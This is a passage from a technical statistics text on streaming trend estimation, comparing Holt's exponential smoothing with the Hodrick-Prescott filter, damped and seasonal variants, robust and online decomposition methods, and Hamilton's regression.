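Wolf and colleagues' method would replace the smoothing parameter of 400,000 with about 163,000 and multiply the gap by 1.04. For the quarterly US credit ratio, this lowers the correlation with the two-sided gap from 0.65 to 0.54. A regulator who cares mainly about crises should compare the warnings each value produces, since resemblance to the two-sided filter is little reason to choose either.

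### What a free β adds

Holt's method can do more than compute the HP trend, because the HP filter in Alfaro and Drehmann's result corresponds to only one curve of possible values for $\alpha$ and $\beta$. This curve ties $\beta$ to $\alpha$, so a trend whose level reacts quickly must also have a slope that reacts quickly. At $\alpha=1$ the curve gives $\beta=1$, and the forecast extends the latest change in the data indefinitely.

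Many series need a level that adapts quickly and a slope that adapts slowly. For the Australian air passengers in the previous section, the fitted $\alpha$ was about 0.83 and the fitted $\beta$ was near zero. On the HP curve, the same $\alpha$ would require a $\beta$ of 0.71. With that $\beta$, the unexpectedly high passenger number for 2010 would have raised the slope from 2.1 million to about 6.8 million passengers a year. The extreme case is a random walk with steady growth, which has $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$, and no value of $\lambda$ gives these parameters.

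A small change to the probability model shows what is missing. Suppose that the trend also receives permanent shocks to its level, with variance $\sigma_3^2$, which leave the slope alone. A shop that gains a large customer is an example. Repeating the covariance calculation gives

$$\beta=\frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}-\frac{\sigma_3^2/\sigma_e^2}{\alpha(2-\alpha)},$$

so the best $\beta$ is smaller than the HP value whenever such shocks occur. The HP model has no place for them, and interprets every lasting jump as a sign that the slope has changed.

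The other practical difference is how people set the parameters. Phillips and Shi, in *Boosting the Hodrick-Prescott Filter*, observe that users of the HP filter almost universally rely on standard settings. Forecasting software, by contrast, fits Holt's parameters to past errors by default. A forecaster could choose $\lambda$ by forecast error too, but anyone fitting the parameters has little reason to stay on the HP curve, $\beta=\alpha/(2-\alpha)$, unless the history is too short to determine $\alpha$ and $\beta$ separately. In that case, staying on the curve leaves only one parameter to fit, as does fixing $\beta$ at a small value for a series whose level jumps.

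## Flattening trends, seasonality, outliers and uncertainty

Holt's method assumes that the current slope will last through the forecast horizon, and that every forecast error contains some information about the level and slope. Many series break both assumptions: growth slows down, sales peak every December, and sensors malfunction. Small changes to the equations can reduce the resulting errors, which better values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ do not remove.

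### Trends that flatten

When a rise levels off, Holt's forecasts are too high, and the excess grows with the horizon. In the earlier ramp example, one step after the ramp stops, the level is 19 and the slope is 1.5. The forecast 12 steps ahead is therefore $19+12\times1.5=37$, while the true value will be 18.

Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, added a damping factor $\phi$ (phi), usually between 0 and 1, that shrinks the slope at every future step:

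$$\hat y_{t+h|t}=\ell_t+b_t\sum_{j=1}^{h}\phi^{\,j} .$$

With $\phi=0.8$, the sum is 3.73 for a horizon of 12, and the forecast is about 24.6 instead of 37. As the horizon grows, the forecast levels off toward $\ell_t+b_t\,\phi/(1-\phi)$, which is 25 here.

The full method damps the slope in the updates too. The one-step error is now $e_t=y_t-(\ell_{t-1}+\phi b_{t-1})$, and

$$\ell_t=\ell_{t-1}+\phi b_{t-1}+\alpha e_t,\qquad b_t=\phi b_{t-1}+\alpha\beta e_t .$$

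Running the ramp example through these equations from the start gives a 12-step forecast of 22.4. Setting $\phi=1$ gives Holt's method, and $\phi=0$ gives simple exponential smoothing.

We can read $\phi$ as the probability that a slope survives each step, if it otherwise drops to zero. The expected number of further steps of growth within the horizon is then $\phi+\phi^2+\dots+\phi^h$, so the damped forecast is the average outcome. Gardner and McKenzie (2011), in *Why the damped trend works*, justify the method with a model of this kind, where $\phi$ measures how persistent trends are. A slope lasts for four more steps on average when $\phi=0.8$, and for 19 when $\phi=0.95$. Because persistence is measured in steps, the value of $\phi$ depends on the length of a step, and 0.8 per month corresponds to about 0.993 per day.

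Damping makes forecasts worse when the growth continues. If the ramp had gone on, Holt's forecast of 44, made at time 6 for time 18, would have been exactly right, but damping it with $\phi=0.8$ lowers it to 27.5. The full damped method also lags on a steady ramp. With $\alpha=\beta=0.5$ and $\phi=0.8$, its one-step forecasts are permanently 1.33 too low on a ramp that rises by 2 per step, compared with 4 for simple smoothing.

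Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often real trends fade. Gardner and McKenzie compared the two methods on 1,001 business, economic and demographic series from a forecasting competition. They chose the parameters to minimize the one-step forecast error on the earlier part of each series. The table gives the absolute errors on the later part, as percentages of the actual values.

| Steps ahead | Holt, mean | Damped, mean | Holt, median | Damped, median |
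|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.7 | 8.3 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 19.7 | 17.9 | 9.1 | 9.3 |
| 12 | 19.9 | 16.7 | 10.2 | 9.3 |
| 18 | 24.8 | 21.7 | 13.0 | 11.9 |

Damping helped most at long horizons. It reduced the mean error more than the median error, so much of its benefit came from avoiding very large errors. In a subset of 111 series, the fitted models damped the trend in only about 20 percent of the annual series, most of which had strong trends, and in more than 70 percent of the quarterly and monthly ones.

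Starting values mattered even more in this test. The original competition found them by running Holt's method backwards through the data, and the method's mean error 18 steps ahead was 48.3 percent. Gardner and McKenzie started both methods from a fitted straight line, which cut Holt's error to 24.8 percent. Comparing the damped method with a badly started Holt's method would have greatly overstated the benefit of damping.

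On 3,003 series from a later competition, fitting produced a damped slope in 84 percent of cases when the starting values came from the first five observations, and in 70 percent when they came from the whole fitting period. It produced plain Holt in only 10 and 2 percent, respectively. In about two-fifths of the series, fitting combined damping with $\beta=0$, so the slope fades from its starting value and later observations have no effect on it. These settings may describe a short history well, but they work poorly for a stream. With $\phi=0.9$, only half a percent of the starting slope remains after 50 steps, and from then on the method is simple smoothing and lags behind any new trend. A forecaster who gets this result should refit regularly or keep $\beta$ above zero.

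Gardner concluded in his review that applying a damped trend to every series is hard to beat. A damped trend is a sensible default for forecasts more than a few steps ahead, unless there is a specific reason to expect steady growth.

### Seasonality

Holt's method has no term for seasonality, so it treats part of a seasonal pattern as slope. For example, quarterly sales might repeat 110, 100, 90 and 100 every year. Once Holt's method with $\alpha=\beta=0.5$ has settled into this cycle, its slope is 2.4 in the peak quarter and −2.4 in the trough. At the peak, it therefore forecasts sales of 107.9 for the trough two quarters later, when actual sales are 90. Its mean squared one-step error is 110, compared with 50 for always forecasting 100.

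Refitting the parameters does not solve the problem. For this quarterly pattern, setting $\alpha$ to zero minimizes the one-step error, but it also makes the method ignore real changes in the trend. In a smooth twelve-month pattern, neighbouring months are similar, so refitting instead raises the parameters until the level and slope follow the season closely. Forecasts half a year ahead then point in the wrong direction.

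The additive Holt-Winters method instead stores a seasonal effect for each of the $m$ periods in a cycle. In the form that Jiang and colleagues use, a single error updates all the components:

$$e_t=y_t-(\ell_{t-1}+b_{t-1}+s_{t-m}),$$

$$\ell_t=\ell_{t-1}+b_{t-1}+\alpha e_t,\qquad b_t=b_{t-1}+\alpha\beta e_t,\qquad s_t=s_{t-m}+\gamma e_t .$$

The forecast is $\ell_t+hb_t$ plus the latest effect for the season being forecast. With the correct effects of 10, 0, −10 and 0, every error in the example is zero and so is the slope. The method stores $m+2$ numbers. Many textbooks use a different seasonal parameter, which equals this $\gamma$ (gamma) after multiplying by $1-\alpha$.

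The method updates each seasonal effect only once per cycle, so it learns a new seasonal pattern slowly. If the level and slope are right and $\gamma=0.1$, it takes seven years to correct half of an error in the effect for December. Estimating the effects is even harder in the first cycle. For example, a shop that opened in September has no data to distinguish its Christmas peak from growth.

Forecasters usually start with seasonal effects that average zero, but the updates shift that average. According to Gardner, the slope and the forecasts remain correct because the errors in the level and the seasonal effects cancel. The error in the level still matters to anyone who uses the level to estimate the trend. Adding $\gamma e_t/m$ to the level after each update and subtracting the same amount from each of the $m$ seasonal effects corrects it.

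If the seasonal swings grow in proportion to the level, the forecaster can take logarithms of the data first or use the multiplicative version of the method. Some streams have more than one seasonal cycle. James Taylor added a second seasonal equation to forecast half-hourly electricity demand, so that one equation tracked the daily cycle and the other the weekly cycle. The errors were still correlated from one half-hour to the next, so he modelled that correlation too, and the resulting forecasts were more accurate than those of the standard method.

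### Outliers and real breaks

A single high outlier can make Holt's distant forecasts first too high and then too low. Suppose a series has been steady at 100, one faulty reading of 120 arrives, and the series then returns to 100. With $\alpha=\beta=0.5$, the faulty reading raises the level to 110 and the slope to 5, so the 12-step forecast jumps from 100 to 170. Four readings later, the level is almost back at 100, but the slope has fallen past zero to −1.8 and the 12-step forecast is 79.

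Lowering $\alpha$ reduces the disturbance from outliers but increases lag, and fitting by squared error may lower $\alpha$ even if the forecaster doesn't want that tradeoff. In simulations reported in *Robust Forecasting with Exponential and Holt–Winters Smoothing* (Gelper, Fried and Croux, 2010), the average fitted $\alpha$ fell from 0.36 to 0.14 when about 5 percent of the observations were roughly 20 units too high. Outliers therefore make the method respond more slowly even when the data are good.

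Gelper and colleagues limit the size of the error before it enters Holt's equations. If $\hat\sigma_t$ is the current estimate of the typical one-step error, the updates use

$$e_t^*=\begin{cases}e_t & \text{if } |e_t|<k\hat\sigma_t,\\ \pm k\hat\sigma_t & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

with the sign of $e_t$ and usually $k=2$. The estimate $\hat\sigma_t$ must itself resist outliers, so it follows

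$$\hat\sigma_t^2=\hat\sigma_{t-1}^2\bigl[\,0.8+0.2\,\rho(e_t/\hat\sigma_{t-1})\bigr],$$

where $\rho(x)=2.52\,[1-(1-x^2/4)^3]$ for $|x|\le2$ and 2.52 beyond that. Since $\rho$ cannot exceed 2.52, a single error can raise $\hat\sigma_t$ by at most 14 percent, however large it is. The method also uses medians to find starting values, and it fits $\alpha$ and $\beta$ with a criterion that limits the influence of large errors.

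If $\hat\sigma$ is 2 when the faulty reading arrives, the error of 20 counts as 4.6, and the 12-step forecast rises by 16 instead of 70.

The simulations tested the methods on 1,000 series of 100 observations each. On clean data, the robust method was slightly less accurate, with a mean squared one-step error of 1.86 against 1.76 for the ordinary method. With outliers in both directions, its error was 2.10 against 7.00, and with only high outliers it was 2.21 against 32.26. Gelper and colleagues also forecast monthly sales of telephone extensions in Canada just after a price promotion had produced two extreme values. The mean squared error over the next five months was 2,423 for ordinary Holt-Winters and 37 for the robust version, though this is a single series chosen to illustrate the problem.

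A common alternative is to fit a straight line to the latest 20 or so observations and replace any value more than two standard deviations from it. This did better than no cleaning when there were outliers, but on clean data from one model with a wandering trend it raised the mean squared error from 1.58 to 4.25, because it replaced good observations whenever the trend bent. *Time Series Using Exponential Smoothing Cells* (2017) warns that when methods clean the data and then apply standard Holt-Winters, standard optimisers stop finding reasonable starting values and parameters as noise and outliers increase.

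#### Accepting a real change

The first reading after a permanent jump looks exactly like an outlier. The table shows the level after a reading of 120, both when the series then returns to 100 and when it stays at 120. Both methods use $\alpha=\beta=0.5$, and the robust method starts with $\hat\sigma=2$.

| Readings since the change | Outlier: Holt | Outlier: robust | Lasting jump: Holt | Lasting jump: robust |
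|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110.0 | 102.3 | 110.0 | 102.3 |
| 2 | 107.5 | 101.7 | 117.5 | 106.0 |
| 3 | 104.4 | 101.0 | 121.9 | 111.5 |
| 4 | 101.7 | 100.4 | 123.6 | 117.7 |

After the outlier, the robust level is always closer to 100 than Holt's level is. After the jump, the robust level takes four readings to get as close to 120 as Holt's level does in two. Gelper and colleagues acknowledge this delay, which occurs because their method treats the first few observations after a shift as outliers.

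The robust method eventually adapts to the new level because each large error still moves the level and slope a little, and repeated large errors raise $\hat\sigma_t$, which widens the limit. A filter that discarded every reading more than two standard deviations from its forecast, and left $\hat\sigma$ unchanged, would stay at 100 forever.

Gelper and colleagues suggest adding a rule that detects breaks, or letting the smoothing parameters vary over time. A simple rule is to restart the level at the median of the latest readings after three limited errors in a row with the same sign. This rule responds to a real break with a delay of three steps, and a fault that lasts for three readings can trigger it by mistake. If the forecaster knows of a change in advance, such as a new price, no detection is necessary. Gardner cites a recommendation to adjust for such changes inside the smoothing equations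 instead of correcting the forecasts afterwards.

### Forecast intervals

A forecast also needs a range. Its width comes from the variance formula that explained shrinkage in the previous section:

$$\sigma_e^2\Bigl[1+\sum_{j=1}^{h-1}(\alpha+\alpha\beta j)^2\Bigr].$$

The 1 represents the unknown error at the target date, and the sum represents the effect of the $h-1$ earlier errors, which will change the level and slope. The formula assumes that one-step errors are uncorrelated and have constant variance $\sigma_e^2$. If the errors are also normal, a 95 percent interval is the forecast plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the forecast variance. With $\alpha=\beta=0.5$, the standard deviation 12 steps ahead is $7.2\sigma_e$, and lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 reduces it to $2.9\sigma_e$. The damped method replaces $j$ with $\phi+\dots+\phi^j$, so $\phi=0.8$ with $\alpha=\beta=0.5$ gives $4.1\sigma_e$.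 Holt-Winters adds $\gamma$ to the term in brackets whenever $j$ is a whole number of seasonal cycles.

Gardner warns against the popular shortcut of multiplying the one-step standard deviation by $\sqrt h$, which is correct only for a random walk ($\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$). For 12 steps, the shortcut's multiplier is 3.5. This is less than half the correct value when $\alpha=\beta=0.5$, but too large when $\beta$ drops to 0.1.

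Even the correct formula tends to give intervals that are too narrow, because it assumes that the model is right and ignores errors in the fitted parameters. *Local and Global Trend Bayesian Exponential Smoothing Models* (2023) reports that, across groups of competition series, 90 percent intervals from automatically chosen exponential smoothing models contained between 79 and 88 percent of outcomes.

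A forecaster can replace the normal distribution with the method's own past errors. The simplest version takes the quantiles of the past one-step errors, rescales them to the standard deviation that the formula gives for horizon $h$, and adds them to the forecast. The interval then widens at the rate given by the formula but takes its shape, including any skewness, from the data. *Probabilistic forecasting via post-processing prediction errors* (Zaborowski, Lipiecki and colleagues, 2026) tested this and three related methods on 14,407 monthly series, with forecasts from exponential smoothing and two other models. Averaged over horizons of 1 to 12 months, every variant improved on the normal distribution, by up to 4.6 percent on a score that combines accuracy and narrowness of range. Errors from the fitting period worked better than errors from separate forecasts in 11 of 12 comparisons, so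 a forecaster can get this modest improvement without repeatedly refitting the model.

### Uncertainty in the level itself

A forecast interval describes where a future observation may fall. Someone who monitors a machine or a patient may instead want to know how uncertain the current level is. *Online Bootstrap Inference for the Trend of Nonstationary Time Series*, by Thomas Nagler, Tobias Brock and Nicolai Palm, gives a method that updates an estimate of this uncertainty with every observation.

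The amount of information in an exponentially smoothed level depends on the weights, not on the length of the stream. If the weights on past observations are $w_1,w_2,\dots$ and add up to one, the effective sample size is

$$\nu=\frac{1}{w_1^2+w_2^2+\dots}.$$

For independent noise, the level is as precise as a plain average of $\nu$ observations. In simple smoothing $\nu=(2-\alpha)/\alpha$, which is 9 for $\alpha=0.2$, however long the series. For Holt's method with $\alpha=\beta=0.5$, $\nu$ is only 2.2.

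When the noise is correlated or its variance changes, the effective sample size alone does not give the standard error, but a bootstrap can estimate it by simulating the estimation error many times. At each step, the online version multiplies the difference between the new observation and the previous smoothed value by a random number with mean zero, then feeds the product into a copy of the smoother. About 100 copies run in parallel, each with its own random numbers, and the spread of some of their outputs estimates the standard error. Successive random numbers within a copy are correlated, which preserves much of the correlation in the noise.

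The remaining copies determine how wide the band must be. A 90 percent band is meant to contain its target throughout the monitoring period with 90 percent probability. This is stricter than 90 percent coverage at each time, which would allow many misses in a long stream. The method recalibrates the width at the end of successive blocks, each twice as long as the last.

Each new observation requires one update per copy, so the computation per observation and the memory stay constant however long the stream has run. An ordinary block bootstrap, which resamples stretches of past data, has to reprocess the entire history each time.

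Nagler and colleagues tested bands designed to cover their target 90 percent of the time. For each setting, they simulated 150 series of 3,500 observations, including some with trends, seasonal patterns and random jumps. When the noise had a correlation of 0.3 from one step to the next, coverage was above 90 percent. At a correlation of 0.6, it was slightly below 90 percent when the effective sample size was small. Two methods that assume independent noise did much worse. Results were similar for Brown's double smoothing, which is Holt's method with linked parameters.

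These bands are meant to cover the smoothed mean, which is the value the smoother would give if it received the true trend without noise, and this can differ from the trend itself. If sales grow by 100 units a month, simple smoothing with $\alpha=0.2$ has a smoothed mean 400 units below the trend, so a band can always cover the smoothed mean and still miss the trend every month. Holt's method removes this lag when the trend is a straight line, but its smoothed mean can still differ from the trend after a turn. The ramp example has no noise, so the level of 19.25 at time 7 is exactly the smoothed mean, while the trend is 18.

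The bands widen when the trend moves, because the differences that enter the copies then include the lag. Nagler and colleagues show that this can make the bands too wide for the smoothed mean, but it does not guarantee that they contain the trend.

To cover the trend itself, the forecaster has to assume a limit on how fast it can change. *A Novel Theoretical Framework for Exponential Smoothing* (2024) provides such a bound for simple smoothing. If the trend never changes by more than $K$ per step, the long-run mean squared error of the level is at most the variance due to noise, including its correlation, plus

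$$\frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{\alpha^2}K^2 .$$

The square root of this term is the largest possible lag, which is 400 units for $K=100$ and $\alpha=0.2$. If $K$ is right, widening the band by this lag on each side turns a range for the smoothed mean into a range for the trend.

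## Other ways to run an offline filter on live data

Offline filters need observations that a live forecaster does not yet have. The forecaster can replace the missing observations with forecasts, wait for some of them to arrive, or change how the filter treats the end of the series. The forecaster can also use a one-sided method designed to estimate the same kind of trend. Several of these approaches work well enough to make offline filters useful in live forecasting.

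### Adding forecasts before filtering

The ordinary Hodrick-Prescott (HP) filter already relies on a forecast, because its newest trend estimate is correct only if the future follows the latest trend line. A forecaster with a better forecast can append it to the data, run the filter on the longer series and read off the trend at the last real observation.

Suppose the forecaster appends $m$ forecasts $f_{T+1},\dots,f_{T+m}$ at time $T$, and let $w_j$ be the weight of the value $j$ steps later in the trend at $T$. Once the $m$ actual observations have replaced the forecasts, the trend at $T$ has changed by

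$$\sum_{j=1}^{m}w_j\,(y_{T+j}-f_{T+j}).$$

The revision is a weighted sum of forecast errors, so the method is only as good as the forecasts. In the earlier series 0, 0, 3 with $\lambda=1$, a fourth observation of 0 lowered the HP trend at time 3 by 1.30. If the forecaster had first appended a forecast of 1, the trend at time 3 would have been 1.58, and the observation would have lowered it by only 0.30. Appending a forecast of 8 would have given a trend of 3.70 and a revision of −2.42, which is larger than the revision without a forecast.

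The idea dates back to at least 1999, when Regina Kaiser and Agustín Maravall proposed it using forecasts from a statistical model. *Real-time Reliable Output Gap Estimates based on a Forecast Augmented Hodrick-Prescott Filter* (Porcellotti, 2024) instead uses forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey of economists in the United States. For each date from 1968 on, Porcellotti takes the output figures published at the time, appends the survey's median forecasts for the current quarter and the next four, and applies the HP filter with $\lambda=1600$.

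The correlation between real-time and final output gaps rose from 0.58 to 0.85, and the share of quarters in which they had opposite signs fell from 40 to 22 percent. The standard deviation of the revisions fell from 0.97 to 0.54 times that of the final gap. Forecasts from a regression on the latest four values of the series raised the correlation only to about 0.75. These forecasts used no outside information, so some of the gain came from replacing the filter's poor straight-line forecast with a better one.

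Five quarters of forecasts solve only part of the problem. With $\lambda=1600$, the next five observations carry only about half of the weight that a mid-series trend value gives to all later observations. The filter still fills in the quarters after those five with a straight line. When Porcellotti added regression forecasts beyond the survey's horizon, the correlation rose only from 0.85 to 0.87, because distant forecasts are less accurate.

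A stable estimate may not be useful, so Porcellotti also used the real-time gaps to predict other variables. For example, if output is above its trend, growth should be slower than usual later. The table gives the forecast errors with the extended filter divided by those with the ordinary one-sided filter.

| Quarters ahead | Output growth | Unemployment | Core inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
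| 4 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| 12 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 1.03 |

The gains for growth and unemployment are substantial. The gain for core inflation, which leaves out food and energy prices, is small and disappears with broader measures of inflation. The comparison also favours the extended filter over the ordinary one, because its gap includes the survey economists' predictions of growth over the next few quarters. Someone who only wants to forecast growth could use the survey directly.

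This limits the method's value for forecasting generally. If a retailer has a good forecast of next month's sales, passing it through a filter will not improve it. Appending forecasts to the data makes sense when the forecaster wants the trend itself, as with the output gap, or has outside forecasts for the next few steps and needs to look further ahead. It helps little if the appended forecasts come from Holt's method, because they add no information beyond Holt's level and slope.

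### Waiting for some of the later data

A forecaster can also wait $k$ steps before reporting the trend, when $k$ of the missing observations have arrived. If the probability model behind the HP filter holds, we can calculate how much this helps. The table gives both errors as percentages of the noise's standard deviation, for $\lambda=1600$ and a long history.

| Delay in quarters | Standard error of the trend | Typical revision still to come |
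|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 38 |
| 2 | 36 | 27 |
| 4 | 30 | 19 |
| 8 | 25 | 8 |
| 12 | 24 | 5 |

Waiting a year halves the typical revision, and waiting two years removes about four-fifths of it. The necessary delay grows with the fourth root of $\lambda$. Bank regulators use $\lambda=400{,}000$, and at that value the same four-fifths reduction takes eight years, which is far too long for a warning of a banking crisis. With $\lambda=1$, a delay of one or two steps is enough.

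Delayed HP values are cheap to compute. The forecaster runs Holt's equations with the HP filter's parameters and keeps the last $k$ levels. When a new observation arrives with one-step error $e_t$, the level from $j$ steps ago changes by $g_je_t$, where

$$g_0=\alpha,\qquad g_1=\alpha(1-\alpha)(1+\beta),\qquad g_j=(2-\alpha-\alpha\beta)\,g_{j-1}-(1-\alpha)\,g_{j-2}.$$

For $\lambda=1600$, the four preceding levels move by 18, 16, 14 and 12 percent of the error. Each update takes $k$ more multiplications than Holt's method, however long the history is. The L1 filter can't be updated this way.

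The delay is acceptable if the decision can wait. An analyst who wants to know whether a price change in March altered the growth of sales can wait until June. If a sensor sends a thousand readings a second, a delay of 100 readings is a tenth of a second, which matters little to someone who plans maintenance by the day. Epidemiologists often accept a delay too. *Real-Time Estimation of COVID-19 Infections* makes estimates each day for dates one to ten days earlier, because many people infected this week will not appear in case reports until later.

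Delaying the estimate does not help with forecasting from today. The improved value describes the trend $k$ steps ago, so a forecast $h$ steps ahead would have to extend it by $h+k$ steps and would miss any recent change of slope. Under the HP model, the latest level and slope estimates already contain all the information in the data about the future.

### Restricting the trend near the end

To steady the end of an L1 trend, the epidemiologists mentioned earlier made two changes to the filter. In the notation used for the L1 filter above, the modified problem is to minimise

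$$\frac12\sum_{t=1}^{n}(y_t-\tau_t)^2+\lambda\sum_{t=2}^{n-1}|\tau_{t-1}-2\tau_t+\tau_{t+1}|+\gamma\sum_{t}\omega_t(\tau_t-\tau_{t-1})^2$$

subject to $\tau_n-2\tau_{n-1}+\tau_{n-2}=0$. The constraint keeps the last three trend values on a line. The third sum penalises changes in level near the end, with weights $\omega_t$ that grow towards the newest observation.

For the series 0, 0, 3, 0 with $\lambda=0.5$, the constraint rules out the kink that the ordinary L1 filter placed at time 3. The new trend is the straight line (0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2), and the prediction for time 5 is 1.5 instead of −0.83.

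The extra penalty flattens the final slope. On the first three observations, if the penalty applies only to the last step with weight 1, the slope becomes $1.5/(1+\gamma)$, so $\gamma=0.5$ reduces it from 1.5 to 1. This is similar to damping in Holt's method, except that the penalty shrinks the estimated slope as well as the forecasts.

*Real-Time Estimation of COVID-19 Infections* introduced both changes for a smoother, cubic version of the L1 filter, which also had to infer past infections from case reports. To choose $\lambda$, the procedure leaves out every third value and predicts it from its neighbours. It then chooses $\gamma$ by how well the fit predicts reported cases one day ahead, over seven recent days. In tests on the 50 US states and 200 large counties from October 2020 to June 2021, each change reduced the average error considerably, and using both reduced it most. The error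 was measured against estimates computed months later from more complete data, so the tests measure how closely the method's real-time estimates match its own later ones.

The same restrictions make it harder to detect a real turn. Goldwasser, Hu and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this trade-off in *Estimating Time-Varying Epidemic Severity Rates with Adaptive Deconvolution*, where they estimated the share of hospital patients who would die of COVID-19. They chose a curved trend for estimates made with hindsight, but used a trend made of flat steps in real time because it was the most stable in their tests. In effect, they gave up estimating a slope at the end of the series. They also advise ignoring values near the boundaries in the hindsight estimates.

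Error bands for these trends have less theoretical support. *Fast, Frequentist Estimation of Epidemic Reproduction Numbers* (2026) tries an L1 penalty with end restrictions on influenza data, but prefers splines because they provide confidence intervals more naturally. It still considers the L1 version reasonable when the true signal changes abruptly.

Another modification limits the influence of extreme observations. In a simulation in MacroFilters' *Solving the End-Point Problem in Real-Time*, a guide to a statistical software package, adding data from the pandemic's collapse in output changed such a filter's trend estimate for late 2019 about half as much as it changed the HP filter's. However, the simulation set the threshold for extreme values using the complete sample, which a forecaster in 2020 would not have had.

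### One-sided windows and incremental decomposition

Engineers who monitor computer systems may have to process many thousands of readings a second. They often use STL, an offline method that uses repeated local smoothing to split a series into a trend, a seasonal pattern and a remainder. Mishra, Sriharsha and Zhong (2022) adapted STL for live data in *OnlineSTL*. Their version ran for more than a year at the software company Splunk.

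OnlineSTL estimates the trend with a weighted average of the latest $L$ observations. An observation $i$ steps old has a weight proportional to $(1-(i/L)^3)^3$, which falls smoothly from one to zero. The weighted average age of the observations is about $0.32L$, so when a series rises at a constant rate, a trend estimate from 1,000 observations lags by about 318 observations.

Mishra and colleagues acknowledge the lag and reduce it by smoothing twice. They subtract the first trend estimate from the data, smooth the remainder with the same weights, and add the result to the first estimate. This is equivalent to Brown's double smoothing with a different set of weights, so it removes the lag on a straight trend but leaves more noise in the estimate.

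OnlineSTL estimates the seasonal pattern by exponentially smoothing the detrended values from the same point in each cycle. It stores about four values for each step in the longest season, however long the stream runs. Mishra and colleagues report that, with a season of 1,440 steps, it processes on the order of 10,000 observations a second on one processor core, compared with about 100 for ordinary STL, which has to start again with each new observation.

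A newer method, OneShotSTL (2023), needs a fixed amount of computation per observation. In *LGTD*, Sophaken, Rattanakornphan and colleagues (2026) compared both online methods with STL and their own offline method, LGTD. The nine artificial series they used each had 2,000 observations and noise with a standard deviation of 1. The trend was a straight line, a rise followed by a fall, or a path with abrupt breaks. The table gives the mean absolute error of the trend, with the first column calculated from the published averages.

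| Method | Season of fixed length | Season changes abruptly | Season length drifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OnlineSTL | 5.9 | 9.2 | 10.5 |
| OneShotSTL | 4.1 | 55.9 | 40.7 |
| STL (offline) | 0.2 | 1.4 | 10.6 |
| LGTD (offline) | 1.2 | 2.0 | 7.6 |

OneShotSTL was the better of the two online methods when the season had a fixed length, but it failed badly when the length changed. OnlineSTL was less sensitive to such changes. Both had errors several times larger than the noise even in the easiest case, so most of the error must come from lag or from seasonal movements wrongly included in the trend estimate. The offline methods could use later observations, which explains part of their advantage. All methods ran with their recommended default settings, and tuning might have changed the ranking.

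OnlineSTL took 10.1 seconds for 100,000 observations in this comparison, which agrees with the speed its developers reported. OneShotSTL took 0.8 seconds, much of it spent starting the program. Both are fast enough for most streams, but a Holt-Winters update is simpler and needs less memory. Decomposition is therefore most useful when a stream has several long seasonal cycles, which the standard Holt-Winters method does not handle.

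### Hamilton's regression

James Hamilton proposed replacing the HP filter with the regression mentioned in the first section. For quarterly data, its four predictors are at least $h=8$ quarters old:

$$y_t=\theta_0+\theta_1y_{t-h}+\theta_2y_{t-h-1}+\theta_3y_{t-h-2}+\theta_4y_{t-h-3}+v_t .$$

The prediction is the trend, and the error $v_t$ is the cycle. Hamilton argues that two-year forecasts go wrong mainly because of cyclical events, such as whether a recession occurs. The regression needs no assumption about how smooth the trend is. It removes the trend from any series that up to four rounds of differencing would make stationary, even if the analyst doesn't know how many rounds are needed.

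If the series is a random walk, the best prediction is the value eight quarters ago, so the cycle is the change over two years. If the series is a straight line plus independent noise, the trend is the average of the four old values plus the growth expected since then. This estimate has no lag, and its standard error is half the noise's standard deviation.

The regression uses only old values, so new observations change past estimates only through the fitted coefficients. Porcellotti found a correlation of 0.96 between the regression's real-time and final gaps, compared with 0.85 for the extended HP filter. Despite the regression's smaller revisions, the two methods predicted growth, unemployment and inflation about equally well.

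Moura (2022), in *Why You Should Never Use the Hodrick-Prescott Filter: Comment*, argues that Hamilton's regression shares the faults Hamilton found in the HP filter. One is that it creates patterns in series that have none. Moura applied both methods to US share prices and consumption, two series whose changes are hard to predict. For share prices, the correlation between one quarter's cycle and the next was 0.76 with the HP filter and 0.89 with Hamilton's regression. For consumption, it was 0.81 with the HP filter and 0.90 with the regression.

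On a random walk, nearby values of the cycle are correlated because each is the sum of the latest $h$ shocks. Two values $j$ quarters apart share $h-j$ shocks, so their correlation is $(h-j)/h$. With $h=8$, neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.875, close to what Moura measured. Hamilton mentions this correlation in a footnote, but he sees the filter's advantage as being that information available $h$ quarters earlier should not predict the cycle.

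Moura also thinks the choice of $h$ is as arbitrary as that of $\lambda$. Using four quarters instead of eight would halve the variance of the cycle in a random walk. Moura's other objection is that the estimated trend lags the data. For share prices, it followed the boom of the late 1990s, the crash after it and the 2008 crisis two years late. If economists used the regression to measure potential output, their estimate would tend to rise during recessions and fall once the recovery had begun. In an earlier version of the comment, Moura accepts that the regression improves on the HP filter at the ends of a sample, though perhaps only marginally in practice.

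The timing problem is serious for anyone who needs the current trend. Suppose a series has risen by 2 per quarter for decades, with some noise, and then levels off. The regression's trend keeps rising for eight quarters, and after eleven quarters it is 19 above the plateau. It stays there until the forecaster refits the coefficients. In the noise-free ramp example, which had the same slope, Holt's level was never more than 1.25 too high.

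But a forecaster can use the same regression without the delay, by fitting it to past data and applying it to the latest four values. This gives a direct forecast for $h$ steps ahead. The forecaster can choose between Hamilton's method and Holt's by comparing their past forecast errors at that horizon. Hamilton's method needs enough history to estimate five coefficients, and a separate regression for every horizon.

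### Forecasting with an adaptive amount of smoothing

The best theoretical argument against Holt's method comes from research on online versions of L1 filtering. Tibshirani showed that the offline L1 filter adapts to calm and turbulent stretches of a series better than linear methods do. In *Online Forecasting of Total-Variation-bounded Sequences*, Baby and Wang (2019) asked whether a forecaster who sees only past data can have the same advantage.

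Baby and Wang consider a trend whose absolute changes in level add up to no more than some bound. The forecaster predicts each trend value from earlier noisy observations and is scored by the sum of squared errors over $n$ steps. They show that the best possible total error grows like $n^{1/3}$, apart from logarithmic factors. For any method that applies fixed weights to the data, including moving averages and Holt's method with fixed $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the total grows at least like $n^{1/2}$ in the worst case.

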